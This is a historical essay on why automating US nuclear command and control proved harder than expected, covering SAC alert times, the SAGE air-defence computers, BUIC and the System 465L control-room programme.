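# Why automating nuclear command and control proved harder than expected

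## What nuclear command and control does, and what automation was meant to speed up

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and equipment by which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide on a response and direct their nuclear forces. Americans now usually call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. From the 1950s the United States, and later the Soviet Union, added computers to shorten the time between the first sign of an attack and the response. Several of those systems arrived late and did less than their sponsors had promised. They also created new work for people, who had to prepare data, check output, resolve contradictions and decide whether to believe what a screen showed. It remains unclear how much time automation saved once that work is counted, and how much control over the decision people gave up to save it.

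Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The National Security Council adopted this rule in 1948, and Pentagon guidance repeated it in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The rest of the system brings information to the President or carries orders away. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to the system: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces to carry out orders, and managing those forces day to day. An older list, in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, begins with keeping an up-to-date account of one's own forces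 and weapons. A commander needs to know which bombers are ready before ordering any of them to take off.

### From detection to execution

The work between a launch and a response is of three kinds: calculation, clerical procedure and judgement. Calculation applies a fixed rule to inputs, for example to turn a series of radar returns into a predicted point of impact. Clerical procedure consists of moving, copying, filing and comparing information, which a careful person can do without interpreting it. Judgement is needed when two competent people with the same facts could reasonably disagree. These categories overlap in places, but the distinction matters because the computers of the 1950s could do only the first two kinds of work.

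The chain starts with sensing. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars at sites from California to Greenland follow the missile through the middle of its flight. Transmission comes next, over land lines, undersea cables, radio and satellite links. Computers then process the reports, merging the tracks from many sensors so that analysts can compare them with intelligence, and a display shows the result to a duty crew. Sensing and processing are mostly calculation. Transmission and display were clerical work when people passed reports along by hand and posted them on a board, but machines now do most of it. Even these steps involve some judgement, because whoever writes the rule for which signals count as a missile decides in advance how to treat cases nobody has seen yet.

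The crew checks the automated displays through voice conferences with the sensor sites, so that people at both ends can compare what they see, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of air and missile attack, then judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress, using the sensor data and a personal view of how far to trust it. To support this assessment, the system looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar, since a fault that causes a false satellite reading is unlikely to affect the radar as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls this "dual phenomenology".

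The assessment goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference. The conference and the decision that follows rely entirely on human judgement. A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority sets out the next steps. Military leaders explain the possible attack and the options, and the President decides. A military aide always stays nearby with a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The President can choose one of them or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another.

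Once the President has decided, the work is clerical again by design. In the authentication step, he proves his identity with codes he reportedly carries on a card. He then sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Officers there check that the order is genuine, without reconsidering the decision, and send coded messages to the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines, who carry it out. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the President. The Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

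All of this has to fit inside a missile's flight. A missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might need half that. If the United States means to fire before the warheads land, some analysts estimate that the President has less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. (A country prepared to absorb the first strike and answer with what survives is under much less pressure, and American officials argued over that choice in the early 1960s.)

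### From 45 days to 15 minutes

In the late 1940s, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, planned on taking 45 days to go to war. By the beginning of the 1960s, Wainstein and colleagues write, that had fallen to 15 minutes.

That is a reduction by a factor of more than four thousand, but the two numbers measure different things. The 45 days applied to a force that had to move overseas before it could fight. The 15 minutes was how long the aircraft on alert had to take off, with hours of flying still ahead of them. Even so, the change was enormous. In the early 1950s most bombers could not reach the Soviet Union and return without help, so SAC had to ship aircraft, staffs, fuel and spare parts on an elaborate schedule to bases in places such as Britain and North Africa. From 1954 it began to store nuclear bombs at the bomber bases,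 and it worked towards keeping about a third of its force loaded and fuelled with crews standing by. Better aerial refuelling let it plan, from 1955, to launch the main attack from home. That July its commander, General Curtis LeMay, said that SAC could send 180 strike aircraft within 12 hours of an alert and 880 within 48.

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, 12 hours was too long. SAC drilled its alert crews to take off within 15 minutes. On 30 June 1960 it had 696 bombers and tankers on alert, and its war order called for the first to be in the air within eight minutes of notification and all of them within 15.

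SAC gained the time by putting bombs, fuel and crews next to the aircraft and by changing where the aircraft flew from, with very little help from computers. After that, more of the remaining delay came from getting the alert out and knowing which forces there were to alert. Around 1958 SAC wanted communications to use only a minute and a half of the 15 minutes, but it was some way from that. The telephone system that carried the alert still showed a high rate of malfunctions in daily tests in the middle of that year, and SAC asked for a replacement as close to 100 per cent reliable as possible. LeMay wanted to be able to reach any wing commander in 30 seconds.

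SAC's picture of its own forces was worse. By 1954 so many reports were flowing into the control centre in Nebraska that SAC's commander doubted whether it could keep track of where the force was. On 17 December 1954 SAC recommended that the Air Force develop machines to do most of the "sorting, summarizing, correlating, and displaying" of status reports. These tasks were all clerical work or calculation, and nobody was asking for a machine that would make decisions. The request led to 465L, a programme begun in 1958 to automate SAC's reporting, processing and display.

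The case for such a programme was reasonable, since minutes saved on paperwork could either let the bombers leave sooner or give the commander longer to think. In the 1950s, launching sooner had priority. Wainstein and colleagues describe command arrangements built around launching the retaliatory strike as quickly as possible, and a SAC "in a constant battle with time".

### Always and never

A fast response is useful only if the threat is real and someone with the authority to order the response has done so. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the same handbook, states that each weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. Cortino and Murphy apply the same two requirements to the whole command system, which must always be able to carry out a valid order, in any conditions, and must never allow a launch by accident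 or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019).

Engineers can do much inside the weapon to satisfy both requirements. American designs must keep the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, to no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. One safeguard is a switch that closes the firing circuit only when it receives one particular pattern of pulses. The weapon does not store the pattern that signals human intent, so a person has to enter it.

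No one can honestly quote odds like that for the people and procedures further up the chain, and measures that serve one requirement tend to hurt the other. If a President gives generals advance authority to launch, the President's death no longer prevents retaliation, but more people can start a nuclear war. Presidents were reluctant to grant this authority, according to Wainstein and colleagues. Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm a warning guards against false alarms, but if the attack is real and one of the sensors is broken, the requirement can delay or prevent a response.

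SAC found a partial solution for its bombers. Under a procedure it called positive control, or "Fail Safe", alert aircraft could take off on a warning, fly to a point outside enemy territory and turn back automatically unless they received a coded order to go on. The default was therefore "never", so in a war any bomber that missed the code would have turned back. Between November 1957 and January 1958, SAC flew 65 test missions, and 50 succeeded. Poor crew briefing and deficiencies at supporting radio facilities caused most of the problems, and SAC judged the concept basically sound. The procedure could not work for ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch.

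Time eases the dilemma because a second look at the evidence makes a commander less likely to act on a false alarm or to dismiss a real attack. Without time for a second look, a commander can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other.

The usual safeguard against a machine's mistakes is a human in the loop, meaning that an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American nuclear policy review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The promise does not specify how much that person can find out before approving an action, or how long they have. A decision aid, which sorts, displays or recommends but leaves the decision to a person, keeps a human in the loop by definition. So does a semi-automatic system,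 in which computers propose actions that people must approve. In both, approval can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report.

### How much time a faster machine saves

A small model makes the trade visible. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a step in the chain, say working out which bombers are ready, takes h minutes by hand. A computer does it in m minutes. Somebody then spends c minutes checking the result. With probability p the check turns up an anomaly, such as two reports that contradict each other, and sorting that out takes r minutes more. On average the automated step takes

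m + c + p × r

minutes. Let the manual step take 20 minutes, the machine 1, the check 4 and the repair of an anomaly 25, with anomalies in one run out of five. The average is 1 + 4 + 0.2 × 25, or 10 minutes. Automation has saved 10 minutes. Someone who timed only the computer would have reported 19.

Saving half the time is still a good result, and the model is no argument against using computers. With these numbers, though, a machine ten times faster would cut less than a minute from the total, while halving the rate of anomalies, through cleaner data and fewer contradictory reports, would cut two and a half minutes. People at the time used the term "man-machine interaction" for the work of feeding, reading, checking, correcting and overruling a computer. The formula leaves out some of this work because it covers only the time after someone has prepared and entered the data.

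Although the automated step averages 10 minutes, four runs in five take 5 minutes and the other takes 30, which is longer than doing the job by hand and twice the 15 minutes that SAC's alert crews had to get airborne. There is also no reason to expect p to stay constant in a crisis, when reports come in faster and some of the links may be down. If anomalies turned up in 60 per cent of runs, the automated step would average 20 minutes and save no time.

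The crew can easily save the full 19 minutes by skipping the check. Every run then takes one minute, but one run in five still contains anomalies, which go undetected up the chain to the people who have to decide.

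## SAGE: the first computerised air-defence system

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) gave the Air Defense Command, the part of the Air Force whose job was to find and shoot down Soviet bombers, a computerised control system several years before SAC got one. SAGE linked radars, computers and interceptors across the United States and part of Canada, and it worked in real time, fast enough to act on events as they happened. In *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, Volmar (2019) counts nearly two dozen command and control systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, and traces most of them back to SAGE in some way.

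### Air defence by hand

In 1950 an American air-defence station worked much as a British one had in 1940. A radar operator watched a round screen where each sweep of the antenna left a glowing spot for every aircraft in range. He read a spot's distance and bearing over a telephone headset to a plotter, who marked the position on a large board. After a few marks, the line through them showed the aircraft's course and speed. Somebody else checked by telephone whether the aircraft had filed a flight plan. If nobody could account for it, a controller picked a fighter and guided the pilot towards the target by radio.

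Each of these steps took a person a few seconds, and the work grew with the number of aircraft. Suppose that reading, speaking and marking one plot takes ten seconds (an invented figure), so that one operator and one plotter can make six plots a minute. With six aircraft on the screen, each is plotted once a minute, and a bomber flying at 500 miles an hour moves more than eight miles between plots. With 30 aircraft, each is plotted every five minutes, and the bomber may be 40 miles from its last mark. Extra teams helped up to a point, but neighbouring stations still had to settle by telephone whether two marks near their common boundary were one aircraft or two.

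Few people in Washington trusted this system to stop an attack. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, the command's own history of the programme, reports claims that the radar network under construction in late 1950 would stop between 5 and 30 per cent of an attacking force. A group of scientists meeting in the summer of 1952 estimated that existing and planned defences could stop at most 20 per cent, and thought that a concentrated effort might raise this to 60 or 70. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, was unimpressed by such targets. He told Congress in March 1953 that any defence able to stop a quarter of the attackers was highly capable, and that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. Even stopping 70 per cent would have been little comfort against atomic bombs, since 30 of every 100 bombers would still get through.

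The Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 ended most of the opposition within the Eisenhower administration. In October the National Security Council approved a programme of improvements, including automated data handling, that it expected to cost $20 billion over five years.

### One aircraft through SAGE

SAGE divided the country into sectors. Each had a direction centre, a large concrete blockhouse with an AN/FSQ-7 computer on one floor and the operators on another. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three engineers on the project, describes the system in enough detail to follow a single aircraft through it.

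When a radar on the coast of Maine, for example, detects an object flying in from the sea, equipment at the site turns the echo into a digital message and sends it down a telephone line, so nobody has to read a screen or speak into a headset. The computer at the direction centre converts the range and bearing into a position on the sector's own map. It does the same with reports from every other radar, so it can identify when reports from two stations refer to the same aircraft.

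According to the magazine Canadian Aviation, the computer then displayed the return on a screen, and a photoelectric tube mounted above the screen detected it and the returns that followed and established a track. Tracks started automatically only in areas set aside for this. Elsewhere, an operator had to decide that a few spots in a row were an aircraft and start the track himself. Once a track was started, the computer calculated the aircraft's position and velocity, predicted where it would be next and attached new returns to the track. Operators watched for cases where the computer lost a track or attached a return to the wrong one.

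Once the track was firm, the computer labelled it "Pending", meaning it needed identification. Flight plans of friendly aircraft came in by teletype. The computer set them beside the track for comparison, and an officer made the identification. Operators could point a "light gun", a pistol-shaped light sensor, at an aircraft on the screen and assign it an identification number, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains.

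If the aircraft seemed hostile, the computer showed where various interceptors could meet it and an officer chose one. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, recalled in a series of posts beginning with *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (1989) that the officer did this by "shooting" the target on the screen with the light gun. The computer then worked out the course and radioed guidance commands to the fighter. Later it could also guide the Bomarc, an unmanned missile able to carry a nuclear warhead, to the area, where the missile found the target with its own radar. If the intruder crossed into the next sector, the computer passed the track to the neighbouring centre without a telephone call.

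Everett and colleagues reported that weapon guidance and display requests took several seconds from input to output. For some other functions, new data could take several minutes to pass through the whole system. They gave no figure for how long an officer needed to decide that a pending track was an enemy.

### Why it was only semi-automatic

The designers left some tasks to people because the computers of the day did them badly. Everett and colleagues wrote that operators recognised certain patterns more quickly and meaningfully than any existing machine. Operators could also relay information by voice to places without a data link. SAGE took over nearly all of the calculation and much of the clerical work, but it still needed people, above all for tactical judgements such as identifying an aircraft or committing a weapon.

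The job that remained was different from the old one, though. A plotter had worked steadily through every aircraft. A SAGE operator mostly dealt with the ones that the computer could not settle, such as two tracks that had crossed and might have changed places, or an airliner an hour off its flight plan. (The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later counted this pattern, in which people inherit whatever the designer could not automate, among the "ironies of automation".)

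The computer also limited what the operator saw of the battle. Every two and a half seconds it generated about 200 types of display. Some were always on a given operator's screen, he could ask for others, and the computer could show him urgent ones whether or not he asked. A second, smaller tube showed such things as the weather at airbases or why the computer had just rejected his last action. An officer in front of a plotting board could see every mark the plotters had made, whereas an officer at a SAGE console saw what a programmer had decided beforehand that someone in his job would need. With hundreds of reports arriving every few seconds, there was probably no better way, but it moved some control over the decision from the officer on duty to the programmers.

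Even with automation, SAGE needed large crews. More than a hundred officers and airmen ran a sector from its direction centre, with up to 50 at consoles in a single room. Earnest remembered about 50 consoles per centre, with two people at each. Keeping a hundred seats filled for all 168 hours of a week takes more than 400 people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for leave. The computer had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and needed constant maintenance. Because any failure would have left the sector without air defence, the designers installed two complete machines in each centre. One ran the sector while the other stood by or underwent repair. The active machine copied changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute so that the standby could take over within seconds.

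### Programmers and training crews

Much of the new work took place outside the direction centres. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) reports that the central air-defence program had 75,000 instructions and that, with its accompanying software, it came to nearly half a million lines of code. The software for 465L, the SAC programme, later grew even larger. Each site needed its own version because coastlines, radars and weapons differed from sector to sector, and every new radar or change of tactics required another change to the program.

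MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which designed SAGE, had promised the master program for August 1956, but hardly anyone knew how to write such a program. According to McMullen, the laboratory admitted in June 1956 that it would probably not be ready before July 1957. The laboratory was short of programmers, and those it had were competing for time on the one prototype computer. The opening of the first sector was postponed from July 1957 to July 1958.

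The Air Force gave most of the programming to RAND, a research corporation that worked largely for it. RAND had come to air defence through psychology. In 1950 one of its consultants, John Kennedy, urged it to study how people behave as parts of a man-machine system, and in 1951 it set up a Systems Research Laboratory to do so. *The Story of SDD*, an internal RAND paper (Marzocco, 1956), describes how a group of fewer than half a dozen people in that laboratory grew within five years into a division of more than 800, with staff all over the country. The division soon left RAND and became the System Development Corporation, which mainly programmed SAGE and trained its crews. IBM, which built the computers, had 7,000 to 8,000 employees working on SAGE at the peak (Noble, *IBM Research Center*).

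Training crews required special equipment. The Air Force could not fly a few hundred bombers every time a crew needed practice, so each direction centre had magnetic tapes that fed simulated aircraft into the computer and recorded what happened. Each centre also had separate rooms for training and simulation. RAND had already developed a similar training system for the manual network, which was one reason it got the SAGE contract. The Air Force also set aside a direction centre at Kansas City for training and software, and gave RAND its own AN/FSQ-7 in California.

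SAGE made m, the machine's own time in the previous section's model, very short. Achieving that took thousands of people several years of preparation, and the work continued afterwards because the program was never finished. Measurements of how quickly the computer turned a radar echo into a track do not include their work.

### Schedule and cost

The Air Force's plans for SAGE shrank quickly through repeated revisions. The dates and numbers below come from McMullen, his sequel *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965*, and Volmar.

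| Plan of | Direction centres | First sector opens | Last sector opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 46 | January 1957 | January 1961 |
| March 1955 | 32 | March 1957 | November 1960 |
| December 1956 | 32 | July 1958 | March 1962 |
| November 1957 | 29 | July 1958 | September 1963 |
| Actually built | 22 | June 1958 | December 1961 (United States), 1963 (Canada) |

The late program explains only part of the delay. The equipment that turned radar echoes into messages was supposed to need 800 vacuum tubes, but by the end of 1955 the design had 3,300. Budget cuts slowed production, and in 1957 the Pentagon froze new construction contracts for several months. The American part of the network was complete well before the date in the last plan because the Air Force had dropped the last sites on the list. It wanted the money for underground centres, which it then cancelled.

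The 46 centres of the 1954 plan were to cost about $1.1 billion. By 1962, with fewer than half that number in service, the programme was costing $2 billion a year, according to Volmar, who gives an estimate of $11 billion for the whole programme. In 1956 the House Appropriations Committee was amazed to learn that the full network's telephone bill might exceed $200 million a year. A bulk discount reduced the estimate to $148 million.

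### Staged tests and a real attack

Before committing to the design, Lincoln Laboratory built a small working model on Cape Cod. McMullen writes that at the end of 1953 the laboratory was preparing to track up to 64 aircraft with one long-range and two short-range radars. Trials like these could show that a computer could track aircraft from radar data and guide an interceptor to one of them, but not how a whole sector would cope with a large force trying to get through.

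Soviet bombers would have tried to jam the radars. In December 1955 Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft units, warned that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jamming and to any break in its communications. Mickelsen had an interest in saying so, since he was fighting to keep SAGE from taking control of his weapons. Earnest had worked for the other side in that dispute and came to the same conclusion. Jamming, he wrote, would have wiped out the radars' range data and made their bearing data less precise, so the tracking programs would not have worked. The Air Force later applied what he called "Band-aids". Earnest was recalling events from thirty years earlier and had left the field in disgust, but his reasoning is sound, because the programs needed both range and bearing to calculate tracks.

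The historian Paul Edwards went further and wrote that the Air Force had fudged its tests under combat conditions to hide the system's flaws. Volmar, who quotes him, finds mistakes in Edwards's account but still thinks the general criticism holds. The charge about the tests is hard to judge without the scores, and McMullen's history, which gives many delivery dates and prices, includes no exercise results for SAGE.

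A simpler problem in a mass attack was capacity. The specification required each centre to handle 400 tracks at once, but the first machines could manage only about 100 because their main memory was too small. Any aircraft counted as a track, so airliners took up part of the 100. IBM began work on a memory eight times as large, which the Air Force planned to retrofit to the first centres. Some officers in Washington wanted to wait until the system met its specification. General Earle Partridge, who then commanded the continental air defences, insisted on having it as soon as possible at whatever capacity, arguing that even a degraded SAGE would be a vast improvement on plotting by hand. He was very likely right about peacetime traffic, but the improvement might have been small in a large raid with jamming, and no exercise result in these accounts shows how large it would have been.

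### Success, failure or garbage can

People who built SAGE tend to remember it as a triumph. The foreword to *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by a SAGE engineer, credits the project with profound effects on computers, information systems and military capability. The first two effects are hard to dispute. SAGE put magnetic-core memory, interactive screens and computers that exchanged data by telephone into daily use on a scale nobody had attempted before. American Airlines' booking system and automated air-traffic control both drew on it, and the project trained a large part of the first generation of American programmers.

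The other view is that SAGE came too late. The Soviet missile test of 1957 took place before the first SAGE sector opened, and SAGE could neither detect nor stop such a missile. The Soviet bomber fleets it was meant to counter never appeared, because the Soviet Union had put its money into rockets. The Air Force began closing direction centres in 1963, including the one at Minot, North Dakota, which was barely two years old.

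Volmar is dissatisfied with both verdicts, especially the first. He argues that nobody in 1950 or 1955 could have predicted the benefits to the computer industry, and that the Air Force did not pay for SAGE to create programmers. Those benefits also do not show whether the AN/FSQ-7 did its job at a reasonable cost. He prefers to explain SAGE with organisation theorists' garbage-can model, in which problems and solutions arise independently in an organisation and become attached to each other largely because they turn up at the same time. MIT had a fast digital computer, Whirlwind, which had lost its original purpose as a flight simulator, and the Air Force had an air-defence problem. Norman Kristy, a RAND analyst who visited SAGE sites in the early 1960s, found a common opinion there that the system "was designed backward".

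The command's own records support this well. In 1952 the Air Defense Command did not want MIT's system. Its commander, General Benjamin Chidlaw, thought it was too far in the future and preferred a less ambitious system from the University of Michigan, adapted from British equipment. The two were supposed to compete. In May 1953 Partridge, then head of the Air Force's research command, told Chidlaw that MIT had won, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". Three years later Partridge was in charge of air defence and was SAGE's most insistent customer. The model explains less well why Washington decided to spend so much on air defence at all. Several committees and the National Security Council argued over that for more than a year, working from estimates of the threat and the cost.

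Volmar also argues that programmes like SAGE allowed the government to act while turning awkward questions about who should command whom into questions of technology. The Air Force's dispute with the Army fits this description. The Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets directly to the Army's anti-aircraft batteries, but the Army refused because it had its own control system, Missile Master. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense ruled that SAGE would have control, but that the Army could keep Missile Master and SAGE's commands would pass through it. Engineers then needed a converter to connect the two systems, because one sent data at 1,300 bits a second and the other at 750. The dispute about authority had become a problem of data rates, and officers at the time could see that joint operation was a long way off.

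### BUIC, the system behind the system

Direction centres were conspicuous above-ground buildings, usually on major airbases, so a few missiles could have blinded the defences before the first bomber arrived. Earnest recalled that MIT had recommended underground sites away from cities and bases. He blamed the Air Defense Command's choice on its liking for bases with good officers' clubs, though this explanation may be unfair.

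The Air Force's first remedy, planned in November 1958, was to build ten hardened underground "Super Combat Centers" with transistorised computers, any of which could take over from the direction centres in its region. They would have added $272 million to a bill of about $2.2 billion, and the Air Force cancelled them in March 1960 for lack of money. In 1961 the Pentagon's research office advised keeping SAGE, which had been built to run an air battle, only as a "pre-battle" system that would watch the sky until the battle began.

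Back-Up Interceptor Control (BUIC) was meant to direct the air battle if missiles destroyed SAGE's direction centres. Its first phase, which reached an initial capability in December 1962, had no computers. Crews at 25 radar stations would take charge of the surviving radars and interceptors and direct them by hand, using more or less the methods that SAGE had replaced. McMullen found it "perhaps ironic" that SAGE was completed at about the time plans for operating after its destruction became solid.

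The second phase put small transistorised computers at radar stations at least 15 miles from any likely target. The Air Force planned 34 of them, each able to follow 40 tracks and control ten interceptions at once, and cut its purchases of new radars to pay for them. In October 1963 the commander of the continental defences calculated that the ten stations expected by mid-1965 could together control about 100 interceptions, which would use less than a tenth of his weapons. Later versions were more capable, and by 1972 the Air Force considered twelve of them and the last six SAGE centres enough for the few interceptors it still had.

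## System 465L: automating the Strategic Air Command's control room

SAC began using its first control-room computer on 20 May 1957, about two and a half years after it asked the Air Force for machines to sort and summarise status reports. The computer, an IBM 704, was in the underground control centre at Offutt Air Force Base, SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, and ran alongside the existing manual system. It soon showed that electronic data processing could do the job, but the control centre's information still lagged behind the force's actual status by an average of 90 minutes, and by six hours at worst. According to Berger (1964), in *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963*, an official Air Force history, the delay came from combining a computer with manual methods of communication and posting.

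Reports still reached Offutt by telephone and teletype. People had to put them into a form the computer could read, and other people had to post the results where the commander could see them. Transmission can explain little of the 90-minute delay, because a teletype of the period printed six to ten characters a second and a 500-character report took about a minute to print. Most of the time was probably spent waiting, first for a free line and then for somebody to deal with the message.

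Delays of this kind build up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerks can process 60 reports an hour and that 75 arrive. The backlog grows by 15 reports an hour, so after six hours it is 90 reports, and a new one waits an hour and a half. After a full day, a new report waits six hours. A faster computer does not shorten this queue if the clerks have to process the reports before the computer receives them, and the queue grows fastest when the force is busiest. SAC was often busy. Wainstein and colleagues write that in 1960 it had an average of 122 bombers and tankers in the air, with a refuelling every 6.8 minutes, and that its large exercises often involved more than 500 aircraft.

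SAC's commander had already objected to such "historical data" when bombers were the only threat, and intercontinental missiles made it much less acceptable. Three months after the 704 arrived, SAC asked for a successor that would also automate the steps before and after computer processing. The Air Force approved the request as programme 465L and issued a formal requirement in February 1958.

### From the airbase to the wall display

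Under 465L, if a bomber wing in Texas lost two aircraft to engine trouble, someone at the base would enter the change at a remote station, a terminal that could both send and receive. The station would encrypt the report, because the network carried material up to Top Secret, and send it over a line at 2,400 bits a second. At seven bits per character, a 500-character report would take about a second and a half.

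The report goes to a switching centre, which reads the address and forwards the message without anyone copying or retyping it. At Offutt an IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-31, checks the report, sorts it, relates it to other reports and stores it. It also compares the new data with plans in its memory, so it can find a shortage if the war plan calls for 12 bombers from that wing and only 10 can fly. Projectors then show the result on a large display, mostly as tables of letters and numbers with some graphics.

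Missile sites had a simpler arrangement. One launch control centre in a group served as the key centre and had its own station for sending and receiving, while the others had a more limited output device.

The engineers planned carefully for breakdowns. Most bases were to have duplicate equipment, the computers had circuits for finding their own faults, and operators had backup ways to enter data. If the power or the automatic input failed, each display kept the last figures it had shown. This is better than a blank display in a crisis, but somebody has to notice that the figures have stopped changing.

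The plan in late 1958 was for seven switching centres: one at Offutt, one at each of SAC's three subordinate air force headquarters, and one each in Hawaii, England and Spain. More than 120 bases and missile sites would have remote stations, and the four headquarters would have computers and displays. SAC also wanted the system to help with training, war games, war plans, flight paths and the use of missiles. These jobs made the software much larger. The planning half alone eventually had about 90 programs, with 300,000 machine instructions and a database of six million words. Most of the planning work had to be finished before a war, so doing it faster would not shorten the response to an attack.

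### Two minutes instead of 90

In March 1963, when 465L was years late, Secretary of the Air Force Eugene Zuckert asked what SAC would gain from it. SAC replied in early April that the finished system would accept, process and display combat reports in less than two minutes, and that the manual system took an average of 90 minutes.

SAC had promised to cut the delay in its information from 90 minutes to two, but a commander with fresher information does not necessarily act sooner. Suppose a wing finds at noon that ten of its bombers cannot fly, and a missile attack begins at 12.30. With a 90-minute delay, the display still counts the ten bombers as ready until 1.30, half an hour after the first warheads land. With a two-minute delay, the commander knows about the problem at 12.02 and can give the most important of their targets to other aircraft. This is a large improvement, and with a missile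 flight of only 30 minutes, it may decide whether the display is useful at all.

The bombers take off at the same moment in both cases, though, because SAC alerted its crews by voice over a separate telephone system. This system ended in a loudspeaker in each wing's control room, and a duty officer could use it whatever the display showed. Warning of the attack came from NORAD's sensors, officers there still had to judge it, and the President still had to decide. 465L could have shortened these steps only indirectly, since a commander who trusted his display might spend less time on the telephone checking on his own forces before giving advice. That might have saved several minutes, but SAC's reply did not estimate this.

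There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. The two-minute figure counted from when the system accepted a report, so it left out the time a wing needed to find out what had happened and enter it. The 90 minutes in the 1957 trial measured how far the control centre lagged behind the force, which is a longer interval. SAC also quoted exactly the average from that trial, so it may have reused a six-year-old figure. SAC was also comparing a measurement of the old system with a promise about the new one, in a paper written to defend the programme.

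SAC had just gone through its most serious alert with the old methods. Wainstein and colleagues report that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, SAC readied 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles for war within 24 hours and kept an average of 65 loaded B-52s in the air. It could do this despite a slow display because each wing could carry out its part of the plan without a display. The display mattered more to a commander who wanted to change the plan, or to know what was left after part of it had failed.

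SAC's argument about reaction time was also slightly odd by 1963, because two years earlier the Pentagon had cut 465L back to a system for peacetime control, doubting that it could survive a missile attack. SAC could fairly answer that peacetime lasts until the first warhead lands, and that a commander needs good information in those last minutes. The promised two minutes could help him only during the half-hour before impact.

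### Bids before requirements

The Air Force asked for bids before anyone had written down in much detail how SAC would use the system. Seven companies were interested, and their estimates in July 1958 ran from $89 million to more than $300 million. This wide range suggests that the bidders had different systems in mind. The project office, with help from SAC, drew up a preliminary account of how the system would operate only while the Air Force was comparing the bids. Berger lists the lack of specific detail about SAC's needs among the reasons the cost later rose.

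That detail would have been hard to supply in 1958 even with more time, because some of what a control room does exists only in the habits of the people who work there. If a wing that reported 41 aircraft yesterday reports 14 today, an experienced clerk suspects that someone has swapped the digits and calls to check. If a tanker from one base has landed at another, he knows not to count it twice. He may never have thought of either practice as a rule, so he may not mention it to an engineer who asks about his job.

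Clerks had decided what to do with doubtful reports case by case, using some knowledge of the base and the people at the other end of the line. A programmer has to anticipate each case and decide how the machine should handle it. A strict program rejects a doubtful report, and a person then has to find out what the sender meant. In the model from the first section, this raises p, the share of runs in which somebody has to sort out an anomaly. A lenient program accepts the report and puts a possible error on the wall display for the commander to act on.

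The force the system had to describe was also changing. When the Air Force produced a smaller version of 465L in September 1961, its officials were surprised that the estimate had risen by nearly $12 million. Brockway McMillan, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, traced the increase to eight squadrons of the new Minuteman missile that nobody had included before. He removed the squadrons and some other equipment. SAC asked for part of that equipment back and got it.

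By 1963 the Air Force was planning three more Minuteman wings and retiring its Atlas missiles, its B-47 bombers and many of its tankers. SAC cancelled 465L equipment for eight sites in Britain and Spain. It also identified a dozen bases and missile sites where contractors would install the equipment and SAC would remove it between September 1964 and December 1967. SAC required sites to stay open for at least a year after the system began to work. All but one of the dozen would give at least 16 months' service, which met the rule but was short for equipment that had taken more than five years to arrive.

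SAC had to keep operating while contractors refitted its control room. When it held exercises of its war orders, it sent the installers out of the sensitive areas. During the Cuban missile crisis, it barred them from the underground centre and limited their access at other bases. The crisis delayed the system, and the Air Force moved the date for first use back by a month, to October 1963.

### Writing the programs

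In September 1958 the Air Force gave the contract for 465L to International Telephone and Telegraph, which set up a new division, the International Electric Corporation, solely to build it. The programming went to the System Development Corporation, the former RAND division that had programmed SAGE. It was the obvious choice because hardly any other organisation had written a real-time program of that size.

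Schwartz (1978) recalls in *The Development of JOVIAL* that the SAGE programmers had worked in machine language, writing the elementary instructions of one particular computer. For 465L, the company decided to create a higher-level language, JOVIAL, in which programmers could write statements closer to algebra and have a compiler translate them into machine instructions. Programs in such a language are easier to read and change, which was attractive for a force that kept changing. But the company first had to design the language and write the compiler, and most of the people who began that work had almost no experience with anything similar.

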